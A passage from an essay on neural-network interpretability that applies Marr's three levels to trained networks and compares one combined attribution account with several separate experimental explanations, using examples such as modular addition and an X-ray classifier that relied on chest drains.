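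Zednik and Yao both adapt the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing system. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes them for interpretability research in general. For a cash register, the computational level is that it adds numbers. The algorithmic level is the procedure, such as adding digit by digit and carrying, and the implementation level is the machinery, such as gears or chips. The paper argues that each level contributes something the others lack. As a warning, it cites biology, where researchers mapped all of a tiny worm's neurons and their connections, but the map was not enough to describe how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

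The comparison with the worm is fair but not decisive, because a wiring map leaves out much of what the neurons do. The transformer is a better test, since researchers can record every number in an artificial network. Even there, they could make sense of the layer sums only because they knew that the task was modular addition and could look for a circle of 113 numbers. In Marr's terms, they needed the computational level to interpret the implementation.

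Marr's levels also can't replace the input, group and training levels. His three levels describe a working system, and his example, a cash register, does not learn. How a classifier came to have its background weight is a question about its development, and someone can ask it about either the procedure or the machinery.

### One account or several?

The best argument for a single account is that separate explanations can each be correct and still not show how their parts fit together. For the ten images, only the combined table showed why the landbird on water was the one that helped. Eichin and colleagues make the same argument for layers, data and training steps. Explanations in a shared table also have to be consistent, because they must all add up to the same output, whereas two unrelated methods can contradict each other without anyone knowing which is wrong.

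The best argument for several accounts is that the important questions involve different changes. A person may want to know what would happen with another background, without certain training images or with another optimiser. Each question requires a different experiment, and adding up a record of what did happen can't replace it. The methods can also fail independently, so one can be used to check another. Copying layers between transformers was informative because it did not rely on the influence scores.

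I find the second argument stronger, although the two are compatible. A common table is a good way to account for one training run, and it can suggest which experiments are worth doing. For a collapsed lung that the X-ray network missed, the table could divide the low score exactly among thousands of training X-rays. Someone would still have to notice that chest drains set those X-rays apart, check other patients without drains, and retrain the network on data in which a drain no longer predicts the diagnosis.
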